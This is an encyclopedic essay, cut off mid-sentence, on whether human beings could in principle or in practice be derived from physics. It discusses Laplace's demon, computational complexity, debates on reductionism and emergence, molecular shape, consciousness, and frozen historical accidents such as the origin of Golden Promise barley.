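# Computational irreducibility and whether human beings can be derived from physics

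## What would it mean to derive human beings from physics?

To derive human beings from physics would be to start from the fundamental laws of nature and calculate, without ever having observed an animal or a cell, that chemistry, life, evolution and human minds follow. Four things could prevent this. Physics might not determine the facts of biology and psychology. It might determine them only in combination with many accidents of history, which the laws do not supply. Small errors might grow until they make the answer useless. Or the calculation might be too long to carry out. Computational irreducibility concerns this last obstacle. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states substantially faster than by running it step by step.

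### Laplace's demon

Discussions of this question usually start with a passage near the opening of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902) by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagines an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, "all the forces by which nature is animated" and the situation of everything in nature, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. This intelligence, which later writers called Laplace's demon, would cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom with one formula. For it, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past ...".

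In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) give the demon three abilities. It knows the true rule $\varphi_t$ that carries a system from its present state to its state a time $t$ later. It knows the true starting state $x_0$ without error. And it can calculate $\varphi_t(x_0)$ for every $t$ and every starting state, arbitrarily fast. (Laplace mentions each body's situation but not its velocity. Newton's mechanics needs both, so the modern reading counts velocities as part of the state.) If the universe runs partly on chance, the demon loses its certainty, but Frigg and colleagues point out that it would still make perfect probability forecasts.

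Laplace meant this to apply to people too. On his account, even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it, and a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's. The paths differ only in how much we know about them. His main example was the comet that Edmond Halley had recognised as returning periodically. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit and predicted that it would next pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. By Laplace's account, observation confirmed this. Clairaut needed the law of gravity, records of earlier passages and, in Laplace's words, "immense calculations". Laplace's demon would make the same kind of prediction with no limits on its knowledge or ability to calculate.

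Laplace's claim was still an extrapolation. Van Strien (2014), in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism*, argues that he based his determinism on general philosophical principles, chiefly that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. He could not have derived it from mechanics, because the mathematics needed to show that the equations of motion have a unique solution came later. In *Was physics ever deterministic?* (2021), van Strien finds that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century physicists remained far from accounting for all phenomena with deterministic equations. Laplace himself considered the human mind "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined. Lawrence (2026), in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, thinks the point of the passage is that human beings are ignorant and therefore need probability, which readers miss if they stop at the demon.

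The demon arguably has too much information for this question. If its snapshot shows the universe today, every living person is already in the data as an arrangement of particles, and the demon only has to recognise them. A snapshot from long before the first cell contains no people, so the demon has to derive everything human by calculation. A reasoner with the laws but no snapshot has even less to work with. It can work out only what the laws allow and, given some assumption about how things began, what they make likely.

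Some proposed AI systems would learn science but nothing about people, which raises the question of whether they could infer facts about people from the science. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) traces part of the belief in practically unbounded machine intelligence to Laplace's passage, and argues against it by pointing to chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

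### From physical law to human minds

A derivation has to produce different results at each link of the chain. For chemistry, it must start from the equations for electrons and atomic nuclei and show which combinations hold together as molecules, what shapes these take and how fast they react. For water, it should yield the molecule's bent shape, the liquid's boiling point and its ability to dissolve salt, not just the fact that physics permits water to exist.

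Deriving life from physics requires showing that some mixture of chemicals, under conditions that could occur on a real planet, begins to maintain and copy itself, and roughly how long this takes. A list of the molecules in a cell is not enough. Once things copy themselves imperfectly, evolution begins, and the derivation must show which lineages appear and which die out. This depends on climate, geology and other organisms as much as on the chemistry of any one organism. The last step is to derive what a person perceives, wants, believes and says from their nervous system. Because people also learn from one another, an account of adult human minds must include languages and institutions.

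In principle, one could skip the intermediate links and follow every particle without using the concept of a molecule. The result would be an enormous list of positions. Someone would still have to find the organisms in it and say what they were doing, which requires the concepts of biology and psychology, or some way of arriving at them.

How much has to be derived depends on the target. The most modest target is to show that some complex life is possible. A reasoner who deduced that carbon atoms link into long, stable, varied chains, and that such a chain can carry a sequence which other molecules copy, would have done much of this without deriving anything about animals. It is harder to derive what kinds of organism to expect, for example that some mobile creatures on a planet lit by a star will have organs for detecting light. The hardest target is to derive the humans who actually exist,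 with their actual history. Laplace mentions that his essay grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795 at the normal schools, the new teachers' colleges of revolutionary France. A derivation of actual history would have to produce the revolution, Laplace and his lecture.

People who argue about whether physics "implies" humanity are often arguing about different predictions. An argument that nobody could calculate the lecture of 1795 doesn't refute the prediction about eyes, and a good argument for that prediction doesn't show that anyone could calculate the lecture.

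### Fixed, computable, feasible

"Derivable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the laws of physics and the complete state of the world together determine a fact. It can mean that an unlimited computer could work out the fact from the laws and that state by a step-by-step procedure, however long it took. Or it can mean that a physical machine with finite memory and time could do so.

Determinism is standardly defined as the claim that the laws of nature and earlier conditions together necessitate every event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, there is no agreement on whether it is true. Longley's *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon* distinguishes determinism from the claim that somebody could work out the future. Determinism means that for each state $s$ at a time $t$, exactly one history $h$ obeys the laws and has $h(t) = s$. The other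 claim is that there is a computable operation $\Phi$ that returns this history for any $s$.

Whether physical laws determine an outcome and whether a computer can calculate it are separate questions. Classical mechanics does not determine what happens when three elastic billiard balls collide at exactly the same instant, so there is no determined outcome to compute. The physicist Roger Penrose has raised the possibility of laws that determine everything that happens but whose results no algorithm can compute. Longley thinks this distinction matters little for a system such as a group of planets, which can be described by a finite list of numbers and is governed by ordinary differential equations. To predict the planets' motion to within a chosen error, the demon needs to know their starting state only to within some smaller error. The distinction matters more for fields that vary continuously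 through space, because whether the demon can compute their behavior depends on which measurements it is allowed and which definition of "computable" is used.

The gap between an unlimited computer and a real one is much larger, as an argument in Aaronson (2011), *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates. Two people in conversation exchange a finite amount of information, which Aaronson generously caps at $10^{20}$ bits, before each is satisfied that the other is conscious. One can therefore imagine a table that lists every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply a particular person would give at each point. Because the table is finite, a computer could in principle use it to reproduce that person's side of any such conversation, but the table would be far too large to fit in the observed universe. The argument also starts with the entries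 already filled in, so it leaves open how anyone would obtain them from physics.

### How the cost of a calculation grows

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem, usually written $n$. The size might be the number of atoms in a molecule or cities on a route. If the steps grow like $n^2$, $n^3$, or any other fixed power of $n$, the growth is polynomial. If they grow like $2^n$, so that each extra unit of size doubles the work, the growth is exponential. Even simple problems can produce exponential growth. For example, a row of $n$ on-off switches has $2^n$ possible settings, so the number of steps needed to try them all one by one grows exponentially.

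| Size $n$ | $n^2$ steps | $n^3$ steps | $2^n$ steps | Time for $2^n$ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about $10^{15}$ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | about $10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | about $10^{301}$ | about $10^{284}$ years |

Faster hardware hardly helps when running time grows exponentially with problem size $n$. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle a problem ten times larger if running time grows as $n^3$, but only about ten units larger if it grows as $2^n$.

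The class P contains the problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not there is a quick way to find one. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to decide whether some tour visits each of $n$ cities once and returns home within a given total distance. Checking a tour only requires adding up its distances, but finding one by trying every ordering can take $n!$ attempts. For 20 cities, that is about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ attempts, or 77 years at a billion a second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* records that in 1962 Richard Bellman found a method whose number of steps grows like $2^n n^2$, which is still exponential but comes to less than half a second for 20 cities at a billion steps a second.

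A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it could be adapted to solve every problem in NP efficiently. The travelling salesman problem is an example. Nobody knows an efficient general method for any NP-hard problem, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP. Nearly all complexity theorists, including Aaronson, work on the assumption that P and NP differ.

Some questions about physical systems are NP-hard, but that label guarantees little about how hard they are to solve in practice. It describes the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some NP-hard problems have methods that run in polynomial time on average or on most of the inputs that people care about. The label also describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit. Aaronson compares a method that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps, which is exponential,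 with one that takes $n^{10000}$ steps, which is polynomial. The exponential method takes fewer steps until $n$ reaches about 30 trillion.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Since 1999 researchers had relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and so did Anthropic, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the new methods still grows, but a little more slowly than $n$. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), explains that this gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

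OpenAI's algorithm gives no practical speedup for 3-SAT itself. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note published the day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider went through the parameters in OpenAI's paper and found that the algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms. Szeider's figure applies only to OpenAI's version, and Cook (2026) reports a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. But the example shows that a theorem about growth can overturn decades of assumptions without speeding up any calculation that anyone could run. Similarly, a proof that some family of molecules is computationally hard in the limit does not show that the calculation is infeasible for the particular molecule a chemist is studying.

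Growth rates do help with the link from chemistry to human beings. In a 1972 letter, which Aaronson quotes, the logician Kurt Gödel predicted a mathematical theorem against the mechanistic view of life. It would show that a human body is as unlikely to form within geological time, from randomly scattered particles obeying the laws of physics, as the atmosphere is to separate by chance into its component gases. The limit to geological time matters because almost any arrangement turns up given exponentially long. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists, and argues that blind chance is the wrong comparison. The number of tornadoes needed to assemble an airliner from a junkyard grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially.

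Human brains evolved within about four billion years, so we know that was long enough. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has begun a quantitative theory of what evolution can achieve in a polynomial number of generations, but Aaronson thinks it is nowhere near letting us calculate from first principles whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve.

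## Does physics settle the facts of biology and psychology, even in principle?

If the physical facts did not determine some biological or psychological facts, Laplace's demon could not work those out even with unlimited computing power. Philosophers and physicists discuss this possibility in debates about reductionism, the view that the other sciences reduce in some sense to physics. The term covers several claims, and a person can accept one without accepting another. For example, someone can believe that physical facts fix everything an octopus does and still deny that physics has a useful vocabulary for describing that behavior.

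### Bridge laws and multiple realization

The classic model of reduction comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). On this model, a theory reduces to a more basic one if its laws follow from the laws of the basic theory together with "bridge laws" that connect the two vocabularies. The philosopher Ruth Millikan has an easy example. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, starts from the cooks' law that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and the law follows from a chemical reaction:

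$$\mathrm{NaHCO_3 + H^+ \rightarrow Na^+ + H_2O + CO_2}$$

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, asks what it would take to reduce a science such as psychology or economics to physics. In a law of the form $S_1 \rightarrow S_2$, situations of kind $S_1$ bring about situations of kind $S_2$. Reducing this law requires a physical law $P_1 \rightarrow P_2$ and two bridge laws, $S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1$ and $S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2$. Every kind of thing in the higher science must therefore match a single physical kind as a matter of law.

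Fodor thinks this almost never happens. His example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. People have paid with shell beads (wampum), banknotes and cheques. A physical description that covered every such payment would be a long list joined by "or". An "immortal econophysicist" might compile the list at the end of time, but it would not correspond to any kind in a law of physics. It would also leave out every form of money that people could have used but never did.

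The same problem arises for minds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1967 that an octopus can presumably feel pain even though its brain differs greatly from ours. Philosophers call this multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes it as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds, such as brain states in mammals and electronic states in suitably programmed computers, can realize one psychological kind.

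Putnam also used multiple realization to argue that physics gives bad explanations. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) retells his example of a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides passes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam held that the geometry explains this, and that a description of every atom in the peg and board would be a "terrible" explanation or none at all, because other atoms in the same rigid shapes would have behaved the same way.

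Sober replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. Suppose that cigarette smoke causes cancer through either of two ingredients, and one is more dangerous than the other. Citing smoking as the cause covers more cases, but naming the ingredient gives a more accurate probability of cancer and may help doctors treat the tumour. Sober sees no objective rule for preferring the general explanation to the detailed one. He is also unconvinced by Fodor's objection to lists joined by "or". If each physical version of $S_1$ leads by law to some physical version of $S_2$, we can derive the higher-level law, even if the derivation is ugly.

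Another reply is to reduce psychology one type of organism at a time. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, proposes that within a given type of physical structure, laws link each mental state to a particular physical state. Human pain could then have one physical basis and reptile pain another. Kim compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, so tests on samples of one tell us little about the other. If pain is like jade, there may be no general science of pain. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, disagrees and defends kinds with more than one physical basis as proper objects of science.

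None of this stops the demon from predicting what people will do. Fodor accepts what he calls token physicalism: every individual event that the sciences discuss is a physical event. Sober observes that defenders of the multiple realization argument usually also assume that a system's physical properties at a given moment determine its higher-level properties at that moment. From this he derives the causal completeness of physics:

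$$\Pr(\text{later facts} \mid \text{physical facts now, higher-level facts now}) = \Pr(\text{later facts} \mid \text{physical facts now})$$

Sober assumes, without trying to prove it, that once you know all the physical facts, learning that someone is in pain or owes money does not improve your forecast. Anyone who accepts this, Fodor included, should expect a demon that knows all the physical facts to predict every movement of coins and paper. But the demon may lack the concept of money, and without that concept it would not notice that Gresham's law held.

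### What Anderson denied

Physicists usually begin their version of this debate with *More Is Different*, an article by the solid-state physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepts that everything we know in detail, including our minds, obeys the same fundamental laws. But he rejects what he calls the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows the laws can use them to "reconstruct the universe".

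Anderson's first example is ammonia, which chemists draw as a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The laws of physics treat this pyramid and the same pyramid upside down alike, and Anderson explains that a stationary state, one that does not change with time, must share this symmetry. The nitrogen tunnels back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, and the stationary state is an equal mixture of the two pyramids. Heavier molecules flip more slowly. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image, so in practice one can ignore the symmetry. Physicists call this symmetry breaking.

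Anderson challenges the reader to predict ammonia's flipping from quantum mechanics without picturing the molecule as a pyramid. In larger systems, the right picture can be very hard to find. He says physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold materials, for 30 years before they did so.

People often read Anderson as saying that such things do not follow from the laws. *Philip Warren Anderson*, a memoir by the physicists Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025), says he argued that emergent phenomena "cannot be deduced from their fundamental parts". Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, object to a similar reading by the physicist George Ellis. They point out that Anderson called reductionism a view "which I fully accept", and that he nowhere says deduction is impossible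 in principle.

The article mostly supports them, though one passage is ambiguous. Discussing football-shaped atomic nuclei, Anderson says that a computer starting from the laws would have to do "two impossible things". It would have to solve a problem with infinitely many particles, since shape is strictly defined only in that limit, and then apply the answer to a finite nucleus. The demon could skip the infinite case and calculate the energy levels of the actual nucleus. It would get the right numbers whether or not it noticed that they resemble those of a spinning football. Human physicists needed the idea of a football shape, which Anderson says came from an inspiration based on everyday intuition.

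### Weinberg against Laughlin and Pines

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg defended reductionism in a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books. His "grand reductionism" is the view that nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, with allowance for initial conditions and historical accidents. He distinguishes this view from advice about how to do research. A forecaster may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but cold fronts behave as they do because of the properties of air and water, which chemistry and physics explain in turn. Weinberg thinks psychology, too, has no independent principles.

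Anderson (2002), reviewing Weinberg's book *Facing Up*, agreed with "99% of his opinions" but disputed this one. He saw science as "more web than tree", because principles such as irreversibility, broken symmetry and adaptive evolution turn up in many sciences and need not depend on the details of the underlying fields. Natural selection, for instance, would work on anything that copies itself with inherited variation, whatever it is made of. Weinberg could agree with that, since a demon that calculated the behavior of such things would still find them evolving.

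The physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines went further in 2000. Laughlin and Pines, in *The Theory of Everything*, start with the Schrödinger equation for a collection of electrons and atomic nuclei. In shortened form, it is

$$i\hbar\,\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial t} = H\Psi, \qquad H = -\sum_j \frac{\hbar^2}{2m}\nabla_j^2 \;-\; \sum_a \frac{\hbar^2}{2M_a}\nabla_a^2 \;+\; V$$

Here $\Psi$ is the wavefunction, from which physicists calculate the probability of each measurement result. The two sums give the energy of motion of the electrons (mass $m$) and of the nuclei (masses $M_a$), and $V$ is the energy of their electrical attraction and repulsion. Laughlin and Pines accept that this equation is correct for air, water, rocks and people, but they argue that it has revealed "exactly nothing about many things of great importance".

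Laughlin and Pines argue partly from the computation needed to solve the Schrödinger equation, which grows exponentially with the number of particles. Their other argument is meant to hold in principle. Measurements on superconducting rings show that the magnetic flux through a ring comes in multiples of $hc/2e$, which depends only on constants of nature. Laughlin and Pines argue that since nobody can solve the equation for a whole ring except approximately, nobody can deduce an exact result from it. They attribute the exactness to "higher organizing principles", in this case symmetry breaking, which would give the same result even if the microscopic equation were different. They say that someone locked in a room with only the equation could not work out such principles without experiments.

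This argument is weaker than it looks, because one can prove an exact result without solving the equation exactly. Drossel (2019), in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics*, explains why the flux comes in whole units: the wavefunction of the superconducting current must have the same phase again after one trip around the flux. Given that the electrons have paired up and formed a superconducting state, the exact unit follows. And if a result would survive a change in the microscopic equation, then many different equations imply it, including the true one. (Renormalization theory explains when such details drop out.)

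The locked room is more persuasive as a description of how people make discoveries, although they sometimes predict new effects from theory. In 1962 Brian Josephson calculated that pairs of electrons would tunnel between two superconductors, before anyone had recognised the effect in an experiment. But he was working from a theory of superconductivity that physicists had built after decades of measurements.

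### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), applies the weak sense to large-scale patterns that follow from small-scale rules and starting conditions but can be found only by simulation. A traffic jam that drifts backwards while its cars drive forwards is a rough example, although some jams can be predicted with a formula. David Chalmers defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent when the truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from the truths about its parts. Laplace's demon, with unlimited time, could work out weakly emergent patterns but not strongly emergent phenomena.

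Drossel argues that strong emergence is common in ordinary solids and liquids. As a student, she noticed that derivations supposedly starting from quantum mechanics kept bringing in things the theory does not contain, such as a direction of time or atomic nuclei with definite positions. She cites the physicist Anthony Leggett, who thinks nobody has come close to deriving even Ohm's law, the rule for electrical resistance, from microscopic principles alone. The published derivations need extra assumptions that people would hardly have thought of without knowing the answer.

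Luu and Meißner work on atomic nuclei, where physicists calculate with protons and neutrons instead of the quarks inside them. They regard every such successful prediction as deducible from quarks in principle, although nobody can yet carry out many of the deductions. They dismiss strong emergence as unfalsifiable and no worthier than astrology. They suggest that people have applied it to whatever science could not yet explain, as they might once have done with the rainbow.

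The comparison with astrology seems unfair. A derivation can disprove the claim that a particular phenomenon is strongly emergent, as happened with the rainbow. But Drossel's evidence concerns the derivations that physicists have managed so far. A missing step might be one that nobody has found yet, and an added assumption might describe the system's surroundings or starting state. Much better evidence for strong emergence would be electrons in a metal or a brain moving differently from how quantum mechanics predicts, given everything around them, but no experiment has shown this.

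### Do molecules get their shapes from physics?

Molecular shape is the best-known candidate for a gap between physics and chemistry. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, but at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. The Schrödinger equation is identical for the two because it includes the charges and masses of the particles but no term for which atoms are bonded to each other. It also treats all directions in space alike, so the lowest-energy state of an isolated molecule does not point in any direction.

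To find molecular structures, chemists use a method that Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer introduced in 1927. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so chemists treat the nuclei as fixed in some arrangement $R$. They solve the Schrödinger equation for the electrons to get an energy $E(R)$, then repeat this for other arrangements. A structure is stable if any small change in the arrangement raises $E(R)$.

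The chemist Guy Woolley argued in *Must a Molecule Have a Shape?* (1978) that shape enters the theory when chemists treat the nuclei as fixed, and that the exact stationary states of an isolated molecule have no shape. Building on this, the philosopher Robin Hendry argues that chemists assume molecular structure in their calculations and have not explained it, which leaves room for structure to be strongly emergent.

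But chemists do not have to know the structure in advance. For two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen, a computer can search $E(R)$ and find one valley at ethanol and another at dimethyl ether. The equation gives the possible structures, but which one is in the flask depends on the sample's history.

Physicists have also recovered structure without fixing the nuclei, at least in very small systems. In *On the Emergence of Molecular Structure* (2011), Edit Mátyus and colleagues studied systems of three charged particles, two of them identical. Two electrons and a proton form a negatively charged hydrogen atom, while two protons and an electron form the simplest molecule. The equation has the same form for both, with different masses. As the researchers varied the masses, the calculated distribution of the identical pair changed from an atomic pattern, densest at the centre, to a hollow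 shell. One would expect such a shell from a dumbbell of fairly definite length that points in no particular direction.

We still have to explain why we find a sugar molecule in one of its two mirror-image forms and never in a mixture of both. Drossel notes that several authors connect this with the measurement problem, the puzzle of why a quantum measurement has a single result. The philosophers Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert argue that the two problems are the same. Collisions with air molecules and light quickly erase any observable sign of a mixture, but physicists disagree about whether this is enough to explain a single result. If Franklin and Seifert are right, the gap is in our understanding of quantum mechanics, and chemistry doesn't add another.

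### From particles to water, and to pain

Even after the demon has calculated where every molecule goes, it still has to recognise that some of them make up a lake. On Nagel's model this requires bridge laws, and if people can learn those laws only by observation, physics alone is not enough to identify the lake.

Chalmers and Frank Jackson, in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), argue that no extra bridge laws are needed. They imagine an ideal reasoner who has four kinds of information:

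- $P$: all the truths of microscopic physics, including the laws.
- $Q$: all the truths about conscious experience, such as what it is like to taste salt.
- $T$: a "that's all" clause, which rules out anything beyond what the other information requires.
- $I$: the reasoner's own location, meaning who they are and what time it is.

They claim that for any ordinary truth $M$, the reasoner can know $(P \wedge Q \wedge T \wedge I) \rightarrow M$ a priori, that is, without further observation. For example, suppose $M$ is the truth that water is H₂O. From $P$ the reasoner calculates that H₂O fills the lakes, falls from clouds and boils when heated. $Q$ adds how it looks and tastes to people, $I$ picks out which lakes are the local ones, and $T$ excludes a second, undetectable liquid in the same places. Anyone who has the concept of water can then conclude that this stuff is water. They don't need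 a definition, just as people can judge whether someone in a story knows a fact without being able to define knowledge. Chalmers develops the idea at length in *Constructing the World* (2012), which starts from Laplace's demon.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had attacked this kind of view in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). They think scientists accept that water is H₂O because this gives the simplest overall account of the evidence, and that nobody could derive it from the concept of water. Chalmers and Jackson answer that their reasoner already has all the evidence and can apply standards of simplicity to it without new observations. The two sides therefore disagree about whether such standards can be justified without experience. This matters a great deal in epistemology but not much for prediction, because a reasoner allowed to use ordinary scientific inference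 will identify the water either way.

Consciousness is a harder case, so $Q$ is listed separately. We recognise water largely by what it does, and physics describes what things do. But pain also feels a certain way, and that seems to be something more than its causes and effects. Chalmers argues that we can conceive, without contradiction, of a being physically identical to a human that feels nothing, and concludes that $P$ does not imply $Q$. Jackson argued for a similar conclusion in 1982 with the story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something. Jackson later changed his mind and accepted that the world is entirely physical.

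Block and Stalnaker argue that pain could be a brain state even if nobody can deduce that it is. They imagine two groups of future historians, one studying Mark Twain and the other Samuel Clemens. Once the groups discover that these were the same man, it makes no sense to ask why the two were always in the same place. Chalmers and Jackson reply that someone who knew enough lower-level facts about the nineteenth century could deduce that Twain was Clemens. They argue that pain is different because no such deduction seems available.

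Weinberg admits that consciousness "poses the greatest challenge to reductionism". He imagines a man called George and doubts that anyone else will ever know how it feels to be George, but he expects science to be able to explain all of George's behavior in principle, including what George says about his feelings. If physics is causally complete, the demon could likewise predict that humans would write books about consciousness, but it might not be able to tell whether the writers felt anything.

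### What an ideal reasoner could derive

Suppose a reasoner with unlimited computing power knew the laws of physics and the complete physical state of the world. These positions differ on whether it could predict how all the matter in living bodies moves (or the probabilities, if the laws involve chance), and on what else it would need.

| Position | Could it predict the motions? | What else would it need? |
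|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Yes | Concepts such as money, which group physically different events together |
| Kim | Yes | A separate link between mind and body for each type of organism |
| Anderson | Yes in principle, though no real scientist could | New concepts at each level, to understand the results |
| Laughlin and Pines | Not where organizing principles take over | Experiments that reveal those principles |
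| Drossel | No | Facts about the whole system that the microscopic theory leaves out |
| Chalmers and Jackson | Yes, if physics is causally complete | Facts about experience, its own location and a "that's all" clause |
| Block and Stalnaker | Yes, if physics is causally complete | Standards of scientific inference, to identify water or pain |

Even the positions that answer "yes" do not imply that human beings can be derived from the laws of physics alone. In Chalmers and Jackson's thesis, $P$ covers all of space and time, so it includes the motion of every particle in the hall where Laplace lectured in 1795. The reasoner has to recognise the lecture in that data. The laws alone are also compatible with universes in which nobody gave the lecture.

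## Do the laws fix which history happened?

The laws of motion apply to every tennis ball, but nobody can use them to work out where a ball will land without knowing its starting position, direction and speed. The cosmologist James Hartle uses this example in *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe* to explain why even a complete set of laws would leave most of the world undetermined. *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology* (Gell-Mann and Hartle 2018, first published in 1989) lists three things that every prediction needs: the laws that govern the particles, the initial quantum state of the universe, and information about our particular history.

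To derive human beings from the laws of physics, a reasoner would also need the starting state of the universe and the outcomes of a vast number of chance events. The reasoner would then have to know where in the result to look. Even after calculating every galaxy, they would still need to know which one contains the Earth.

### Initial conditions

In a classical universe, describing the starting state would take an enormous amount of information. Hartle estimates that a fairly coarse description of the visible universe at one moment would fill about $10^{81}$ compact discs, more than anyone could make from all its planets, stars and galaxies. He thinks that if the laws were deterministic, a description of the beginning would probably have to be just as detailed.

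Quantum mechanics allows a much simpler beginning. Hartle and Stephen Hawking proposed a one-line formula for the universe's initial wavefunction. Hartle estimated that the formula and all the textbooks a student needs to understand it would fit on one disc. *A Long View of Particle Physics* (2012) goes further, suggesting that the initial state might not be independent of the laws. Physicists have not confirmed either proposal, but if both are right, a reasoner might be able to derive the initial state.

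Knowing the wave function of the universe would not be enough to derive the details of its history. Gell-Mann used to ask Hartle, "If you know the wave function of the universe, why aren't you rich?" Hartle answers that the wave function gives a probability for every event, but that the probability it gives for a rise in London share prices tomorrow is likely to be about 50%. He concludes that any final theory short enough to be discovered is too short to predict everything.

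### Frozen accidents

When a radioactive nucleus emits an alpha particle, all directions are equally likely. Gell-Mann (1996), in *Plectics*, says that even someone who knew the laws and the initial state exactly could not predict the direction. Most chance events make very little difference to the future. A few have many lasting consequences, and Gell-Mann calls these "frozen accidents".

One of his examples is Henry VIII, who became king because his older brother Arthur died. That death led to all the coins and charters with Henry's name on them, and to the later succession of monarchs. Henry's reign does not follow from particle physics, but an unpredictable event can still produce a dependable pattern. Anyone who digs up one of Henry's coins can expect to find others like it.

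The handedness of life's molecules may be a much older example. Life mostly uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, not their mirror images. Gell-Mann (2001), in *Simplicity and Complexity*, reports that for forty years theorists tried and failed to explain this by the weak nuclear force, which treats left and right differently. He concludes that it must be an accident inherited from very early life. That is a reasonable guess, but a better explanation could overturn it, and Gell-Mann says we don't know how much of biochemistry was determined by physics.

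Whether something counts as an accident also depends on how precisely we describe it. In *How Nature is Conformable to Herself*, Hartle (2019) suggests that it might have been likely that birds would appear at some point but very unlikely that carrier pigeons would.

### From a radioactive decay to a field of barley

In 1956, plant breeders exposed a British barley variety called Maythorpe to gamma rays. They wanted a malting barley with a short, stiff stem, which is less likely to fall over. One of the resulting mutants became the variety Golden Promise. Nobody can trace the particular decay responsible, but the chain of events would have gone roughly like this:

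1. An unstable nucleus in the radiation source decayed. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of a decay in any given second, but not the moment when it happens.
2. The nucleus released a gamma ray in a random direction, and the ray knocked an electron out of an atom in a barley cell.
3. That electron knocked others loose, which damaged the cell's DNA directly or broke up nearby water molecules into fragments that attacked it.
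4. The cell repaired the DNA incorrectly. From then on, each time the cell divided, it copied the error.
5. Some of its descendants formed grain, so the next generation of plants inherited the error.
6. Breeders noticed a short plant and kept its seeds.

The error disabled a gene that normally makes the stem longer, according to *HvDep1 Is a Positive Regulator of Culm Elongation and Grain Size*, and farmers in northern Britain adopted the variety widely. *Golden Promise-rapid, a fast-cycling and transformable barley genotype* reports that the variety has been the standard barley for genetic engineering for more than twenty years because it grows well in tissue culture. So a single decay in 1956 may have affected which plant many geneticists work on today.

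This was only partly luck. Geneticists have found other short barley mutants with damage to the same gene, and breeders who irradiated enough barley and kept the short plants could expect to succeed eventually. Someone who knew their aims could have predicted short barley, but not this mutation in this plant. Natural selection works similarly when many mutations would solve the same problem.

### Is everyday chance quantum too?

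Most natural mutations begin as copying errors or chemical damage inside the cell, where water molecules constantly jostle the DNA. Radiation causes only a small share. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that quantum effects make the water molecules' jostling random, and that they underlie every kind of chance we successfully describe with probabilities.

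They treat molecules as tiny billiard balls. Quantum mechanics does not allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact sideways momentum, so there is always some uncertainty $\Delta b$ about how squarely two balls will meet. Each collision magnifies it. If the balls have radius $r$ and travel an average distance $l$ between collisions, the uncertainty after $n$ collisions is

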